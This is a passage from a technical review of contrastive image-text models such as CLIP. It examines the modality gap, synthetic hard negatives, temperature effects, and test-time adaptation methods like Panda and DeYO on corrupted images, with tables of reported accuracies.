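In image-only training, all the embeddings come from the same kind of input and share one region of the space, but *Mind the Gap* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that CLIP's image embeddings occupy one narrow cone and its caption embeddings another. Over 5,000 pairs from COCO, the centres of the two groups were 0.82 apart, with all embeddings on a sphere of radius 1. Two randomly chosen captions had an average similarity of 0.51, the figure used above.

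The gap between image and text embeddings exists before training starts. An untrained network already maps almost all inputs into a narrow cone (in one untrained image network, the average similarity between any two inputs was 0.99), and two encoders with different random weights produce different cones. Training then puts little pressure on the cones to move together. *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* (Chowers, Barzelay et al., 2026) points out that the contrastive loss is already close to zero once every image is clearly closer to its own caption than to any other, however far apart the image and text embeddings are as groups.

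Chowers and colleagues also connect the gap to a kind of robustness. After training, they moved all the caption embeddings towards the image embeddings, along a direction in which the captions don't differ. This changes an image's distance to every caption equally, so its nearest caption stays the same. But the model's answers changed less when they added random noise to the caption embeddings or stored them less precisely, and accuracy rose on questions about images when the answers were reworded. The experiments didn't alter the images themselves, so they don't show that a smaller gap would help with blur.

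### Too easy, or partly right

Giakoumoglou and colleagues used a ViT-B/32 model to measure the synthetic captions on 2,000 validation pairs. They called a synthetic caption trivially separable if it was easier than the easiest 10% of real hard negatives. They also compared each synthetic caption's similarity to the image with a random caption's similarity to the image. In the second version of interpolation and extrapolation below, the true caption replaces the image in the formula, so all the inputs are captions.

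| Construction | Trivially separable | Similarity to image, relative to a random caption |
|---|---|---|
| Interpolation with the image | 0.3% | +0.281 |
| Extrapolation away from the image | 87.8% | −0.189 |
| Interpolation with the true caption | 0.6% | +0.133 |
| Extrapolation away from the true caption | 74.0% | −0.096 |
| Mixing | 2.2% | +0.041 |
| Noise | 13.2% | +0.045 |

Extrapolation fails because it subtracts the image embedding from the caption embedding. The resulting negative lies outside the region that real captions occupy and farther from the images, so the model can reject it without learning anything.

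Although interpolated vectors lie where no real caption does, they are the hardest negatives in the table because they contain part of the image's own embedding. With α = 0.25, a wrong caption's similarity to the image rises from 0.28 to 0.54, far above the true caption's 0.30. The group's own measurements for interpolation contradict its general explanation that any blend of image and caption falls into the empty space between the cones and is therefore easy to reject.

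Interpolation's main fault is positive leakage, meaning that the synthetic negative resembles the right answer. Leakage is measured by the negative's similarity to the true caption, which averages 0.19 for a random caption. Interpolating with the image raises it to 0.33, since the image and its caption are themselves similar. Interpolating with the true caption raises it to 0.48. In that case, the numerator of the loss pulls the image towards its caption while the denominator pushes it away from a vector that is up to half that caption. Mixing and noise stay near the random level, at 0.23 and 0.19.

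(The group also reports leakage of 0.41 for extrapolation away from the true caption. That is hard to square with the formula, which subtracts the true caption and should give a negative value for typical hard negatives.)

Combining images and captions can work if the query and its partner stay out of the mixture. Oh, So and colleagues (2022), in *Geodesic Multi-Modal Mixup for Robust Fine-Tuning*, make a negative for one image by mixing the image and caption of a *different* pair. They mix along the surface of the sphere, so the result already has length 1:

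$$m_\lambda(a,b)=a\,\frac{\sin(\lambda\theta)}{\sin\theta}+b\,\frac{\sin((1-\lambda)\theta)}{\sin\theta}$$

Here θ is the angle between the two embeddings and λ is a random mixing weight. The image embedding brings the mixture closer to the cone of images, which makes it a harder negative than an ordinary caption, but no part of the mixture comes from the correct match.

They fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/32 on 16 ImageNet photographs per class and tested it under several natural distribution shifts:

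| Test set | Untouched CLIP | Plain fine-tuning | With mixed negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 62.06% | 65.44% | 67.04% |
| ImageNet-V2 (newly collected photographs) | 54.80% | 55.35% | 57.39% |
| ImageNet-A (photographs chosen because classifiers fail on them) | 29.63% | 20.07% | 20.05% |
| ImageNet-R (artworks and other renditions) | 66.02% | 58.16% | 59.28% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 40.82% | 34.50% | 35.31% |

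The negatives raised accuracy on ImageNet-V2 by about two points. On renditions and sketches, they recovered only a small part of the accuracy lost during fine-tuning, and on ImageNet-A they recovered none of it.

### Accuracy with and without a fixed temperature

Giakoumoglou and colleagues settled on SNAP, a method that uses only mixing and noise. They trained ViT-B/16 models from scratch on CC3M, a collection of captioned web images, and measured zero-shot accuracy.

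| Training | Temperature | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Learned | 10.4% | 8.4% |
| All six, using the image | Learned | 7.6% | 6.8% |
| All six, using the true caption | Learned | 8.7% | 7.5% |
| Mixing and noise | Learned | 10.0% | 8.0% |
| CLIP | Fixed at 0.07 | 10.1% | 8.0% |
| Mixing and noise (SNAP) | Fixed at 0.07 | 11.0% | 9.6% |

With a learned temperature, even the two safe constructions do slightly worse than plain CLIP. Fixing the temperature lowers plain CLIP's ImageNet score by 0.3 points but raises the score with synthetic negatives by 1 point. With a fixed temperature, the synthetic negatives therefore score 0.9 points above plain CLIP at the same temperature and 0.6 points above plain CLIP with a learned temperature.

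With synthetic negatives, the learned temperature falls unusually fast. Training adjusts the logit scale κ = 1/τ, which starts at about 14 and which the software caps at 100, a temperature of 0.01. With mixing and noise switched on, κ reached the cap within half an epoch. Ordinary CLIP training also ends at a temperature of 0.01, but takes longer to reach it.

Giakoumoglou and colleagues don't explain the saturation in detail, but the loss suggests a reason. Its slope with respect to the logit scale is

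$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_i}{\partial \kappa}=-\sum_{j\neq i}p_{ij}\,(s_{ii}-s_{ij})$$

Every wrong caption that scores below the true one pushes κ up, in proportion to its softmax weight and how far below the true caption it scores. Raising κ lowers the loss from all these captions, even if neither encoder learns anything about the images.

Normally this push fades as κ rises and the temperature falls. Suppose the true caption scores 0.30 and 4,095 random captions each score 0.10. The push is 0.031 at a temperature of 0.02 and about 0.000002 at 0.01. With 64 synthetic captions added at a score of 0.28, the push is 0.021 at a temperature of 0.02 and still 0.018 at 0.01. The synthetic negatives therefore keep pushing κ up at temperatures where random captions have almost no effect.

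At the cap, nearly all the training signal comes from the few nearest negatives. With SNAP, many of those will be synthetic vectors that no real caption produces.

Fixing the temperature can also narrow the gap between image and caption embeddings. Yaras, Chen and colleagues (2024) showed in *Explaining and Mitigating the Modality Gap in Contrastive Multimodal Learning* that a fast-falling temperature keeps this gap open. When they trained CLIP from scratch on COCO, the gap was 0.294 with a learned temperature and 0.033 with a temperature fixed at 0.07. The runs with all six constructions in the table above appear to have used a learned temperature. They might do better with a fixed temperature and a smaller gap, but Giakoumoglou and colleagues don't report that comparison.

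A temperature of 0.07 doesn't suit every kind of training. For continued training of a pretrained CLIP, *A Practitioner's Guide to Continual Multimodal Pretraining* (2024) found that values above 0.01 made the model worse, which is consistent with the four-point loss at 0.07 described in the first section. But Oh and colleagues got better results fine-tuning at 0.05 than at 0.01, so the best value evidently depends on the data and the method.

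### Is it the synthesis or just the extra weight?

Adding 64 hard negatives to the denominator also gives hard examples more influence, which is possible without any synthesis. Giakoumoglou and colleagues tested this with controls at the same fixed temperature:

| Added to CLIP | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.1% | 8.0% |
| Copies of random negatives | 10.0% | 8.0% |
| Copies of hard negatives | 10.4% | 8.5% |
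| More weight on hard negatives, as in DiHT | 10.5% | 8.7% |
| Noise only | 10.6% | 8.8% |
| Mixing only | 10.8% | 9.2% |
| Mixing and noise | 11.0% | 9.6% |

Reweighting real negatives accounts for 0.4 points of the 0.9-point gain. Adding noise alone is barely better than copying, which makes sense because a noisy caption keeps a similarity of about 0.975 to the original. Mixing helps more, and it is the construction that produces negatives the batch didn't contain.

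These differences are small compared with the variation between runs. Across three random seeds, SNAP's gain over CLIP with a learned temperature was 1.07, 0.30 and 0.37 points for ViT-B/16. The gain averaged 0.18 points for ViT-B/32 and 1.12 for the convolutional network ResNet-50. All nine differences were positive, so the effect is probably real, but a gap of 0.2 points between two rows of the table is weak evidence of a real difference.

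The number of synthetic negatives matters more than their type. With 16 or 32 per query in each direction, accuracy was about the same as CLIP's, and it was highest with 64. With 512, accuracy fell to 4.3%, even though the batch still held eight times as many real captions as synthetic negatives.

### Cost and limits

SNAP added 3 minutes to a training epoch of 32.5 minutes, or about 9%. It added 8.7% for FLIP, a faster variant of CLIP that hides part of each image during training. SNAP doesn't require running a language model or image generator beforehand.

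However, the models are very weak. The group's copy of CC3M held only 1.7 million pairs because many web links had died, and training on it gave 11.0% on ImageNet, compared with 66.9% for OpenAI's ViT-B/16. On CC12M, with 7.3 million pairs, the gain for ViT-B/16 was similar (34.6% to 35.3%), but this result comes from a single run. Nobody has shown that the method helps with hundreds of millions of pairs, where each batch is larger and already contains harder negatives. SNAP also doesn't filter out false negatives, so a caption that is true of the image can enter the pool of 256 and contribute to the mixtures.

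The gains on compositional tests were modest. With CC12M, accuracy on ARO rose from 51.2% to 54.8% for relations and from 52.1% to 56.3% for attributes, where guessing gives 50%. Winoground scores barely changed. This is roughly what one would expect, since blending the embeddings of two unrelated captions is unlikely to produce the equivalent of "a white dog with a brown frisbee".

The rise on ImageNet-V2, from 8.4% to 9.6%, is the nearest thing to a robustness result in these experiments, but it only covers natural distribution shift. Neither the main experiments nor the appendix tests blurred, noisy or compressed images, or misspelled captions.

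The method could conceivably affect accuracy on damaged images. It treats the synthetic vectors as constants, so training on a synthetic caption directly changes the image embedding but not the embeddings of the captions it was made from. This trains the image encoder, which has to change for accuracy on blurred photographs to improve. Running the finished models on ImageNet-C would be an easy test, but their accuracy on clean images is 11%, so severe corruption would leave little accuracy to compare.

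## Using negatives that keep the corruption and remove the object

Researchers have tested content-destroying negatives on noisy and blurred photographs, but they have rarely tested false captions or synthetic embeddings this way. In 2021, two groups trained image models with these object-free images. Panda, a method published at the AAAI conference in 2026, uses them with CLIP and needs no training. It makes them from the damaged test images and subtracts their average embedding from each test image's embedding.

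### Training on scrambled photographs

Besides the texture images described in the first section, Ge and colleagues tried making negatives by cutting square patches from random places in a photograph and tiling them into a new image, which takes almost no time. A photograph of a dog on a lawn, for example, became a jumble of fur and grass.

In the contrastive loss of their image-only networks, the scrambled version becomes one more wrong answer:

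$$\mathcal{L}_i=-\log\frac{\exp(z_i\cdot z_p/\tau)}{\exp(z_i\cdot z_p/\tau)+\exp(\alpha\,z_i\cdot z_s/\tau)+\sum_{n}\exp(z_i\cdot z_n/\tau)}$$

Here $z_i$ and $z_p$ are the embeddings of two matching copies of the photograph, $z_s$ is the embedding of the scrambled version, and the $z_n$ are the embeddings of other photographs. The factor α makes the scrambled version a harder negative by multiplying its similarity, so at α = 2, a similarity of 0.4 counts as 0.8.

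The results below are averages over three runs on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The scores on corrupted images cover all five severities of ImageNet-C.

| Training | Clean | Corrupted | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added negatives | 77.88% | 43.08% | 28.24% |
| Texture images, α = 2 | 77.76% | 43.58% | 29.11% |
| Patch images, α = 2 | 79.35% | 45.13% | 31.76% |
| Patch images, α = 3 | 75.58% | 44.45% | 34.03% |

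Patch images at α = 2 raised corrupted accuracy by about two points, but clean accuracy also rose by 1.5 points, so the gap between them shrank by only 0.6 points. The half-point gain from texture images is little more than the variation between runs. On the full ImageNet, in a single run, patch images lowered the mean corruption error only from 87.7 to 87.6. Accuracy improved more on sketches than on corrupted photographs, probably because a sketch keeps an object's shape but loses most of its texture.

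Texture is also useful, so suppressing it can reduce accuracy. At α = 3, accuracy on dog breeds fell from 72.9% to 67.6%, although the network still identified the pictures as dogs almost as often (97.7%, down from 97.8%).

Another experiment gives more direct evidence that such negatives can make a network ignore a superficial cue. Contrastive training normally changes the colours of the two copies at random so that the network can't match them by colour alone. Without these changes, the network reached 70.44% on ImageNet-100, and adding patch images as negatives raised this to 76.42%. A scrambled photograph has nearly the same colours as the original, so colour no longer separates the match from the negative. The first section's argument about noise follows the same logic, but Ge and colleagues scrambled clean photographs, so they didn't test it.

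### Adding negatives to positive augmentation

Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding and Improving Robustness of Vision Transformers through Patch-based Negative Augmentation*, started from a weakness of vision transformers, which process an image as a grid of patches. They cut photographs into 32-pixel squares and shuffled them, which usually makes the object hard for a person to recognize. A transformer still classified 57.8% of these images correctly, compared with about 84% of intact photographs.

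To discourage this, they trained classifiers on photographs together with scrambled versions of them, made by shuffling the patches, turning each patch by a random multiple of 90 degrees, or covering the centre of the image with patches from its edge. One loss trains the model to give all 1,000 classes equal probability for a scrambled image. Another pushes its prediction for the scrambled image away from its prediction for the original.

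The study also has nearly all the arms that a claim about negatives needs. It combines them with two kinds of positive augmentation: RandAugment, which applies random edits such as rotation, and AugMix, which blends several altered copies of a photograph. Qin and colleagues left out any edit that overlaps with the corruptions in ImageNet-C. These are the accuracies of ViT-B/16 on ImageNet-C, with the best-scoring kind of negative in each row:

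| Positive augmentation | Without negatives | With negatives | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8% | 52.4% | 1.6 |
| RandAugment | 55.2% | 56.7% | 1.5 |
| AugMix | 57.8% | 58.8% | 1.0 |

The negatives help with or without positive augmentation, but AugMix alone adds 7.0 points, over four times as much as the negatives alone. Choosing the best variant of the negatives slightly overstates their benefit. With RandAugment, the six variants added between 0.2 and 1.5 points.

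When negatives are added to positive augmentation, very little of the gain in corrupted accuracy comes from better clean accuracy, unlike the gain on ImageNet-100. The best variant with RandAugment left clean accuracy unchanged at 79.1%, and the best with AugMix raised it from 78.8% to 79.0%. With RandAugment, the gain also grew with the severity of the corruption, from 0.7 points at severity 1 to 1.7 at severity 5. After pretraining on the larger ImageNet-21k, shuffled patches still raised corrupted accuracy from 67.2% to 68.0%, with almost no variation over four runs.

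This is good evidence that training with negatives that destroy an image's content can make an image classifier slightly more robust to corruption. But neither study trained a text encoder, so they don't show whether the same training would help a model like CLIP.

### Adapting a model while it is in use

Changing the training is no help to someone who already has a CLIP model and a folder of foggy photographs. Test-time adaptation adjusts a model or its embeddings on unlabelled test images as they arrive. Tent, the method that introduced the fully test-time version of this idea according to the survey *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024), makes the model more certain of its own predictions. It measures uncertainty by entropy:

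$$H(p)=-\sum_{c}p_c\log p_c$$

Here $p_c$ is the probability that the model gives to class *c*. With two classes, a 50–50 prediction has an entropy of 0.69 and a 90–10 prediction has 0.33. After each batch, Tent takes a small gradient step that lowers the average entropy. It changes only the normalization layers, which rescale the signals inside the network.

Tent works badly if the predictions are wrong in a consistent way. *Panda* (Deng, Bao and colleagues, 2025) found that CLIP's predictions often are under corruption. Noise can make the model favour certain classes whatever the picture shows. The paper calls this prediction bias and measures it by summing the absolute differences between each class's frequency and the average probability the model gives it. Suppose ten classes are equally common, but the model gives "frog" an average probability of 28% and every other class 8%. The bias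 is then 0.18 + 9 × 0.02 = 0.36. Tent would make the model more confident in its incorrect "frog" predictions, which can increase the bias in the next batch.

Positive augmentation often fails to remove this bias because a cropped copy of a noisy photograph is still noisy. On CIFAR-10-C, positive augmentation reduced the bias for four of the 15 corruptions and increased it for the other 11, while Panda reduced it for all 15.

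### How Panda works

With the default settings, Panda processes a batch of 100 test images in five steps:

1. **Cut.** It divides each image of 224 × 224 pixels into 49 patches of 32 × 32, which gives a pool of 4,900.
2. **Shuffle.** It draws patches at random from the whole pool and assembles ten new images. Each contains bits of many photographs, with no recognizable object but with the same noise or blur.
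3. **Encode.** CLIP's image encoder turns all 110 images into embeddings.
4. **Average.** The mean of the ten scrambled embeddings, $\bar n$, serves as an estimate of what the corruption adds to an embedding.
5. **Subtract.** Panda removes a multiple β of this mean from the embedding $v_i$ of every real image:

$$d_i=v_i-\beta\,\bar n$$

CLIP then compares $d_i$ with the class names as usual. The scrambled images are negatives only in the sense that Panda subtracts them, since no loss pushes them away.

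The effect of the subtraction is easiest to see in the score for one class. If $t_c$ is the embedding of a class name, the new score is

$$d_i\cdot t_c=v_i\cdot t_c-\beta\,(\bar n\cdot t_c).$$

The last term is the same for every image in the batch, so Panda gives each class a fixed penalty, which is larger for classes that resemble the object-free images. Suppose a noisy photograph of a dog scores 0.24 for "frog" and 0.23 for "dog", and the scrambled average scores 0.22 for "frog" and 0.19 for "dog". With β = 0.7, the photograph's "frog" score falls to 0.086 and its "dog" score to 0.097, so the prediction changes to "dog".

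This also suggests a simple control: the average embedding of the 100 intact images. It would contain the same corruption, but much of what distinguishes one object from another would cancel out. The ablation in *Panda* doesn't include this control, so it is unclear how much of the benefit requires scrambling. The ablation does show that shuffling patches within each image works significantly worse than shuffling them across the batch. This fits Qin and colleagues' finding that transformers can often recognize an object from its own shuffled patches.

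### What the theorem says about β

Deng and colleagues justify the subtraction with a model of two classes and a one-dimensional embedding, $v=v_{\text{cls}}+v_{\text{corr}}$. The first part comes from the object and follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The second comes from the corruption and has mean 0 and standard deviation *s*. The correct label is the sign of $v_{\text{cls}}$, but the classifier uses the sign of *v*, so it makes a mistake whenever the corruption outweighs the object and points the other way. The accuracy is

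$$\frac12+\frac1\pi\arctan\frac1s.$$

If the corruption is as strong as the object (*s* = 1), the accuracy is 75%, because the two parts have opposite signs half the time and the corruption is larger in half of those cases.

Now let the negative *n* have the same distribution as the corruption, a correlation *r* with it, and no correlation with the object. Subtracting β*n* changes the variance of the corruption from $s^2$ to $s^2(1-2\beta r+\beta^2)$, so the accuracy becomes

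$$\frac12+\frac1\pi\arctan\frac{1}{s\sqrt{1-r^2+(\beta-r)^2}}.$$

The accuracy is highest at β = *r*. With *s* = 1 and *r* = 0.8, setting β = 0.8 makes the square root 0.6 and the accuracy about 83%. Subtracting half as much (β = 0.4) gives 80%. At β = 1.6 the benefit disappears, because the subtraction adds as much error as it removes. At β = 2 the accuracy is 70%, worse than leaving the embedding alone.

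The appendix extends the result to many dimensions but still makes strong assumptions. It assumes that the object and the corruption are independent parts that add together, and that the negative contains no trace of the object. Blur, for example, removes detail from an object as well as adding a blurry look, and subtraction can't restore that detail.

The theorem also describes a single image with its own negative, while Panda subtracts one average from a whole batch. A high *r* is realistic only if the corruption moves all the embeddings in the batch in roughly the same direction. In *Mint*, Bao, Deng and He (2025) provide some evidence that it does. They found that CLIP's image embeddings become more alike as corruption gets worse, and argued that the encoder adds a shared corruption signal that dilutes the class information.

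The same finding explains why subtraction alone has a limited effect. On CIFAR-100-C, the 100-class version of the test, the spread between the average embeddings of different classes correlated with accuracy at 0.98. Panda subtracts the same vector from every embedding in a batch, so the distances between them don't change. This can correct a bias towards some classes, but it can't separate classes that the corruption has squeezed together. Mint instead updates the normalization layers to move the classes apart.

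### Using the same images to choose what to learn from

DeYO, short for Destroy Your Object, also scrambles test images but subtracts nothing. *Entropy is not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) introduced it as a safer version of Tent. DeYO shuffles the patches of each image separately and measures how much the probability of the predicted class falls:

$$\text{PLPD}(x,x')=p_{\hat y}(x)-p_{\hat y}(x')$$

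Here *x* is the image, *x′* its scrambled version and $\hat y$ the class predicted for the intact image. Suppose a model gives "dog" a probability of 80% for a photograph. If it still gives "dog" 75% after scrambling, the prediction hardly depended on the dog's shape, and DeYO doesn't learn from that image. If the probability falls to 30%, the difference of 0.5 is probably large enough to keep the image. DeYO also requires low entropy, and it gives more weight to images with lower entropy and larger differences.

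This check is needed because a model can be confident in wrong predictions. In Waterbirds, a test that puts some land birds on water backgrounds and some water birds on land, the most confident predictions in the hardest group were the least accurate. Accuracy in that group was 64.9% without adaptation, 54.1% with Tent and 73.9% with DeYO.

Deng and colleagues compared the two uses of scrambled images by replacing DeYO's selection and weighting with Panda's subtraction. On CIFAR-10-C, subtraction scored 68.3% and DeYO 65.5%. On ImageNet-C, the scores were almost equal, at 29.4% and 29.0%. Applying both raised the ImageNet-C score to 31.2%, so the two uses seem to solve partly different problems on that benchmark. On CIFAR-10-C, applying both scored 67.2%, less than subtraction alone.

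### Panda's results and the headline comparison

Deng and colleagues tested Panda at severity 5, with CLIP ViT-B/32 on the two CIFAR tests and ViT-B/16 on ImageNet-C. They compared it with three positive-augmentation methods, which all make 63 altered copies of every test image. TPT uses the copies to adjust learned embeddings that serve as the wording around the class names, TPS shifts the embeddings of the class names, and Zero combines the most confident predictions without updating anything.

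| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 59.0% | 31.8% | 24.5% |
| Panda alone | 61.6% | 33.4% | 26.2% |
| TPT | 62.2% | 32.1% | 25.2% |
| Zero | 63.2% | 29.5% | 24.6% |
| TPS | 63.7% | 33.1% | 25.1% |
| Tent | 62.8% | 35.7% | 25.3% |
| Tent and Panda | 71.1% | 38.4% | 28.2% |

The scores labelled "Panda" in the paper's direct comparison with positive augmentation (71.1% on CIFAR-10-C, 38.4% on CIFAR-100-C and 28.2% on ImageNet-C) are for Tent and Panda together. The paper concludes from them that Panda clearly beats the other three methods. But Panda alone is worse than all three on CIFAR-10-C, slightly better than the best of them on CIFAR-100-C, and better than all of them by at least one point on ImageNet-C.

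A fairer test adds Panda to each positive augmentation method. On CIFAR-10-C, this raised TPT to 63.5%, Zero to 64.9% and TPS to 65.6%, gains of 1.3 to 1.9 points. On ImageNet-C, the gains were 1.9 to 2.5 points. The negatives therefore improve on positive augmentation alone, as they did for Qin and colleagues, but by much less than the headline gain.

The strongest result comes from combining Panda with Tent. On CIFAR-10-C, Panda alone adds 2.6 points to CLIP and Tent alone adds 3.8, but together they add 12.1. Prediction bias explains this well. With Gaussian noise, Tent alone improved slightly at first, then its bias grew and its accuracy collapsed. With Panda, the bias stayed low throughout the 10,000 images. On ImageNet-C with shot noise, Tent alone lowered accuracy from 12.6% to 8.3%, and adding Panda raised it to 18.8%.

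Panda's benefit also varies by corruption. On ImageNet-C, it raised CLIP's accuracy from 11.2% to 14.6% under Gaussian noise but only from 23.3% to 24.1% under defocus blur. Under brightness changes, which do little damage on their own, it lowered accuracy from 54.0% to 53.3%.

The choice of β probably makes the gains look a little too large. For each combination of method and dataset, Deng and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 1.0 and reported the best result. For CLIP alone, they used 0.7 on CIFAR-10-C and 0.4 on ImageNet-C. Someone adapting a model to unlabelled photographs can't measure accuracy to choose β. Panda improved accuracy over a wide range of values, so the selection is unlikely to explain the whole gain, but it matters for improvements of one or two points.

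Panda's clearest advantage over positive augmentation is its speed. For 10,000 images, CLIP took 17 seconds and Panda took 18, while Zero took almost nine minutes and TPT took more than 22 minutes.

### An independent test

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?*, ran more than 20 adaptation methods in the same software, with β fixed at 0.2. On ImageNet-C at severity 5, CLIP ViT-B/16 scored 25.5% and Panda scored 26.9%. That gain of 1.4 points compares with 1.7 in the original Panda paper. TPS scored slightly higher than Panda this time, at 27.4%.

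Panda also still improved Tent, from 26.9% to 31.8%. DeYO scored higher, at 35.0%, without any subtraction. Since DeYO and Tent both update the normalization layers, most of the difference between them must come from how DeYO selects and weights the images.

Huang and colleagues' results also support the argument that positive augmentation can amplify noise. Under Gaussian noise, TPT and Zero lowered CLIP's accuracy from 13.3% to 8.9% and 3.8%, respectively, while Panda raised it to 15.3%. Under reduced contrast, however, Zero raised accuracy from 17.1% to 23.5% and Panda only to 18.7%, so positive augmentation can evidently help against some kinds of corruption.

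Panda lowered accuracy on clean ImageNet photographs from 66.7% to 65.9%. Average accuracy across four natural distribution shifts, including sketches and artworks, hardly changed (57.2% to 57.3%). This is about what one would expect, since Panda removes a shared corruption and clean photographs don't have one.

With ResNet-50, a convolutional version of CLIP, the Panda run reduced clean ImageNet accuracy from 58.2% to 45.2%. Subtraction may not be the cause, because the settings that Huang and colleagues list for Panda include updates to the normalization layers, which the original method doesn't need. Accuracy fell even further, to 36.4%, with BATCLIP, which also updates those layers. For the same reason, their other results for Panda may not measure the effect of subtraction alone.

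### When the images don't share a corruption

Panda assumes that one average describes the damage to every image in a batch. This is reasonable for a fixed camera in fog, but much less so for photographs uploaded by different people, where one may be blurred, another noisy and a third undamaged.

The theorem gives a rough estimate of the loss. Suppose a batch contains equal shares of 15 corruptions that push embeddings in unrelated directions. The average negative then has a correlation of only $0.8/\sqrt{15}\approx0.2$ with the corruption in any one image. With *s* = 1, the best possible accuracy falls from 83% to 75.3%, barely above the 75% without Panda. The loss may be smaller with real corruptions because some are related (three of the 15 are kinds of noise).

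The experiments in *Panda* don't include such a mixture, because every batch contains a single corruption. This is normal in the field. *Local Margin Restoration for Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (August 2026) also treats each corruption as a separate stream. *Bridging CLIP with DINO* (November 2026) includes a suitable test, which shuffles all 15 corruptions into one stream.

Deng and colleagues found that Panda kept improving Tent as they varied the batch size, but they don't report a test on one image at a time. With a single image, all the patches would come from that image, so Panda would have to use the within-image shuffling that did worse in the ablation. Subtracting the result could also remove evidence of the object. A batch of only dogs might cause a similar problem, because its patches would be full of fur and the subtraction would penalize "dog".

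A running average over earlier images might help with single images from a fixed camera, though it would become outdated whenever the corruption changed. Mint keeps running averages for its class means so that it can work with very small batches.

DeYO has been tested in both settings, although on image classifiers and not on CLIP. It always makes its scrambled image from the photograph it is checking, so the two share the same corruption even in a mixed stream. On a mixture of all 15 corruptions at severity 5, a ResNet-50 scored 30.6% without adaptation, 38.3% with SAR (another more cautious version of Tent) and 38.6% with DeYO. DeYO's result varied by 1.3 points between runs, so its lead over SAR is too small to be meaningful. With one image at a time and one corruption per stream, DeYO scored 44.4%, against 34.5% for SAR and 24.7% for Tent. It was still unreliable on some corruptions.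 In fog, its accuracy averaged 20.7% with a standard deviation of 26.8 points, while the unadapted model scored 33.6%.

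## Testing trained models on corrupted and shifted inputs

The evidence on whether training with near-miss captions protects models against damaged inputs is indirect, unlike the evidence for content-destroying negatives such as Panda's. A direct test would run NegCLIP, TripletCLIP or DAC on ImageNet-C, or on an image search with blurred photographs and misspelled captions, and compare each model with the same CLIP fine-tuned without false captions. *Coarse-to-Fine Contrastive Learning in Image-Text-Graph Space* (Singh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared NegCLIP with CLIP on unusual kinds of image, such as sketches, but not on damaged ones. Mao and colleagues compared eleven models on damaged images and captions, but did not include NegCLIP, TripletCLIP or DAC.

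### MosaiCLIP: smaller captions, true and false

Singh and colleagues' own model, MosaiCLIP, gives each image several short texts, some true and some false. It makes them in three steps:

1. **Parse.** A standard parser turns the caption into a scene graph. *HNC* starts from annotations of the picture, but this method needs only the caption. "A brown dog holding a white frisbee" gives two objects, two attributes and one relation.
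2. **Split.** A program takes parts of the graph with one or two objects and turns each into a short text, such as "brown dog", "white frisbee" or "dog holding frisbee". If the whole caption is true, each part should be true as well.
3. **Falsify.** The program swaps objects or attributes, replaces them with words from a list, changes the relation, or attaches a random extra. This could give "frisbee holding dog" or "dog holding frisbee near wooden boat".

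The replacement words come from lists of 1,594 objects, 524 attributes and 50 relations. A randomly chosen attribute can leave the text true, as in "furry dog", and the procedure doesn't check for this.

Training uses up to three true and six false texts per image. Because an image now has several correct answers, the image-to-text half of the loss averages over them:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{image→text}}=-\sum_i\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{k\in P(i)}\log\frac{\exp(s_{ik}/\tau)}{\sum_j\exp(s_{ij}/\tau)}$$

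Here $P(i)$ is the set of true texts for image *i*, and *j* runs over every text in the batch, true or false. The true texts share one denominator, so raising the similarity of one lowers the weight of the others. With three true texts, the loss for an image is lowest when each has a third of the weight, and it can't fall below $\ln 3\approx1.10$. Training therefore pushes the false texts towards zero weight and the three true ones towards equal similarity to the image. The text-to-image half of the loss uses only the true texts.

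Singh and colleagues trained CLIP, NegCLIP and MosaiCLIP from scratch on two web collections of about 11 and 14 million pairs, with two different image encoders. Averaging the four combinations gives these zero-shot accuracies:

| Model | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 9.5% | 30.5% | 13.8% | 27.5% |
| NegCLIP | 9.7% | 30.5% | 13.8% | 28.2% |
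| MosaiCLIP | 13.1% | 36.0% | 17.5% | 33.7% |

NegCLIP stayed within 1.2 points of CLIP in all 16 comparisons. Yet in one of these four settings, its accuracy on the relations in ARO was 82.4%, against 51.0% for CLIP. Training on near-miss negatives greatly improved accuracy on the test that resembles them but did little to help the model recognize sketches or artworks.

MosaiCLIP beat CLIP in all 16 comparisons, by 0.4 to 10.7 points. Singh and colleagues credit its more varied texts, which cover more concepts. The comparison with NegCLIP makes this plausible, since both models train on false captions but only MosaiCLIP adds short true ones. Short phrases such as "white frisbee" also resemble the class names used in zero-shot classification more closely than full captions do. But MosaiCLIP's false texts also differ from NegCLIP's, and the comparison includes no model trained on the true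 phrases alone.

MosaiCLIP also improves results on ordinary images. Its largest average gain was on ImageNet-V2, which consists of fairly ordinary photographs. It also improved image and caption search. In one setting, average Recall@1 was 23.5% for CLIP, 23.7% for NegCLIP and 29.1% for MosaiCLIP. MosaiCLIP therefore seems to be a better model in general, which may be why it scores higher on sketches and artworks.

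None of this shows what would happen with damaged photographs. A sketch lacks colour and texture, but its lines are sharp. CLIP itself does better than ordinary classifiers on sketches and worse under synthetic damage, as the first section described. There is also reason to expect little from MosaiCLIP on blur, because most of its advantage over NegCLIP comes from the text encoder, which never processes the photograph. When Singh and colleagues fine-tuned only the text encoder, MosaiCLIP beat NegCLIP by 3.7 points on ARO's relations and 6.9 on its attributes. When they fine-tuned only the image encoder, the leads were 0.0 and 1.8 points.

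Singh and colleagues also describe MosaiCLIP as robust to noisy captions in its training data. Fine-tuning on a noisy web sample instead of COCO lowered NegCLIP's relation score from 81.7% to 57.8%, while MosaiCLIP's fell from 82.6% to 74.3%. MosaiCLIP's attribute score fell from 78.0% to 66.9%, a slightly larger drop than NegCLIP's, from 72.7% to 63.1%. These drops conflict with the paper's statement that MosaiCLIP performs similarly with either dataset.

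### Covering part of the photograph

In a November 2026 study, Mao and colleagues corrupt the search query but leave the collection being searched intact. For image queries, they cover 25%, 50% or 75% of the photograph with a grey rectangle. For text queries, they use a program to delete the same percentages of the words.

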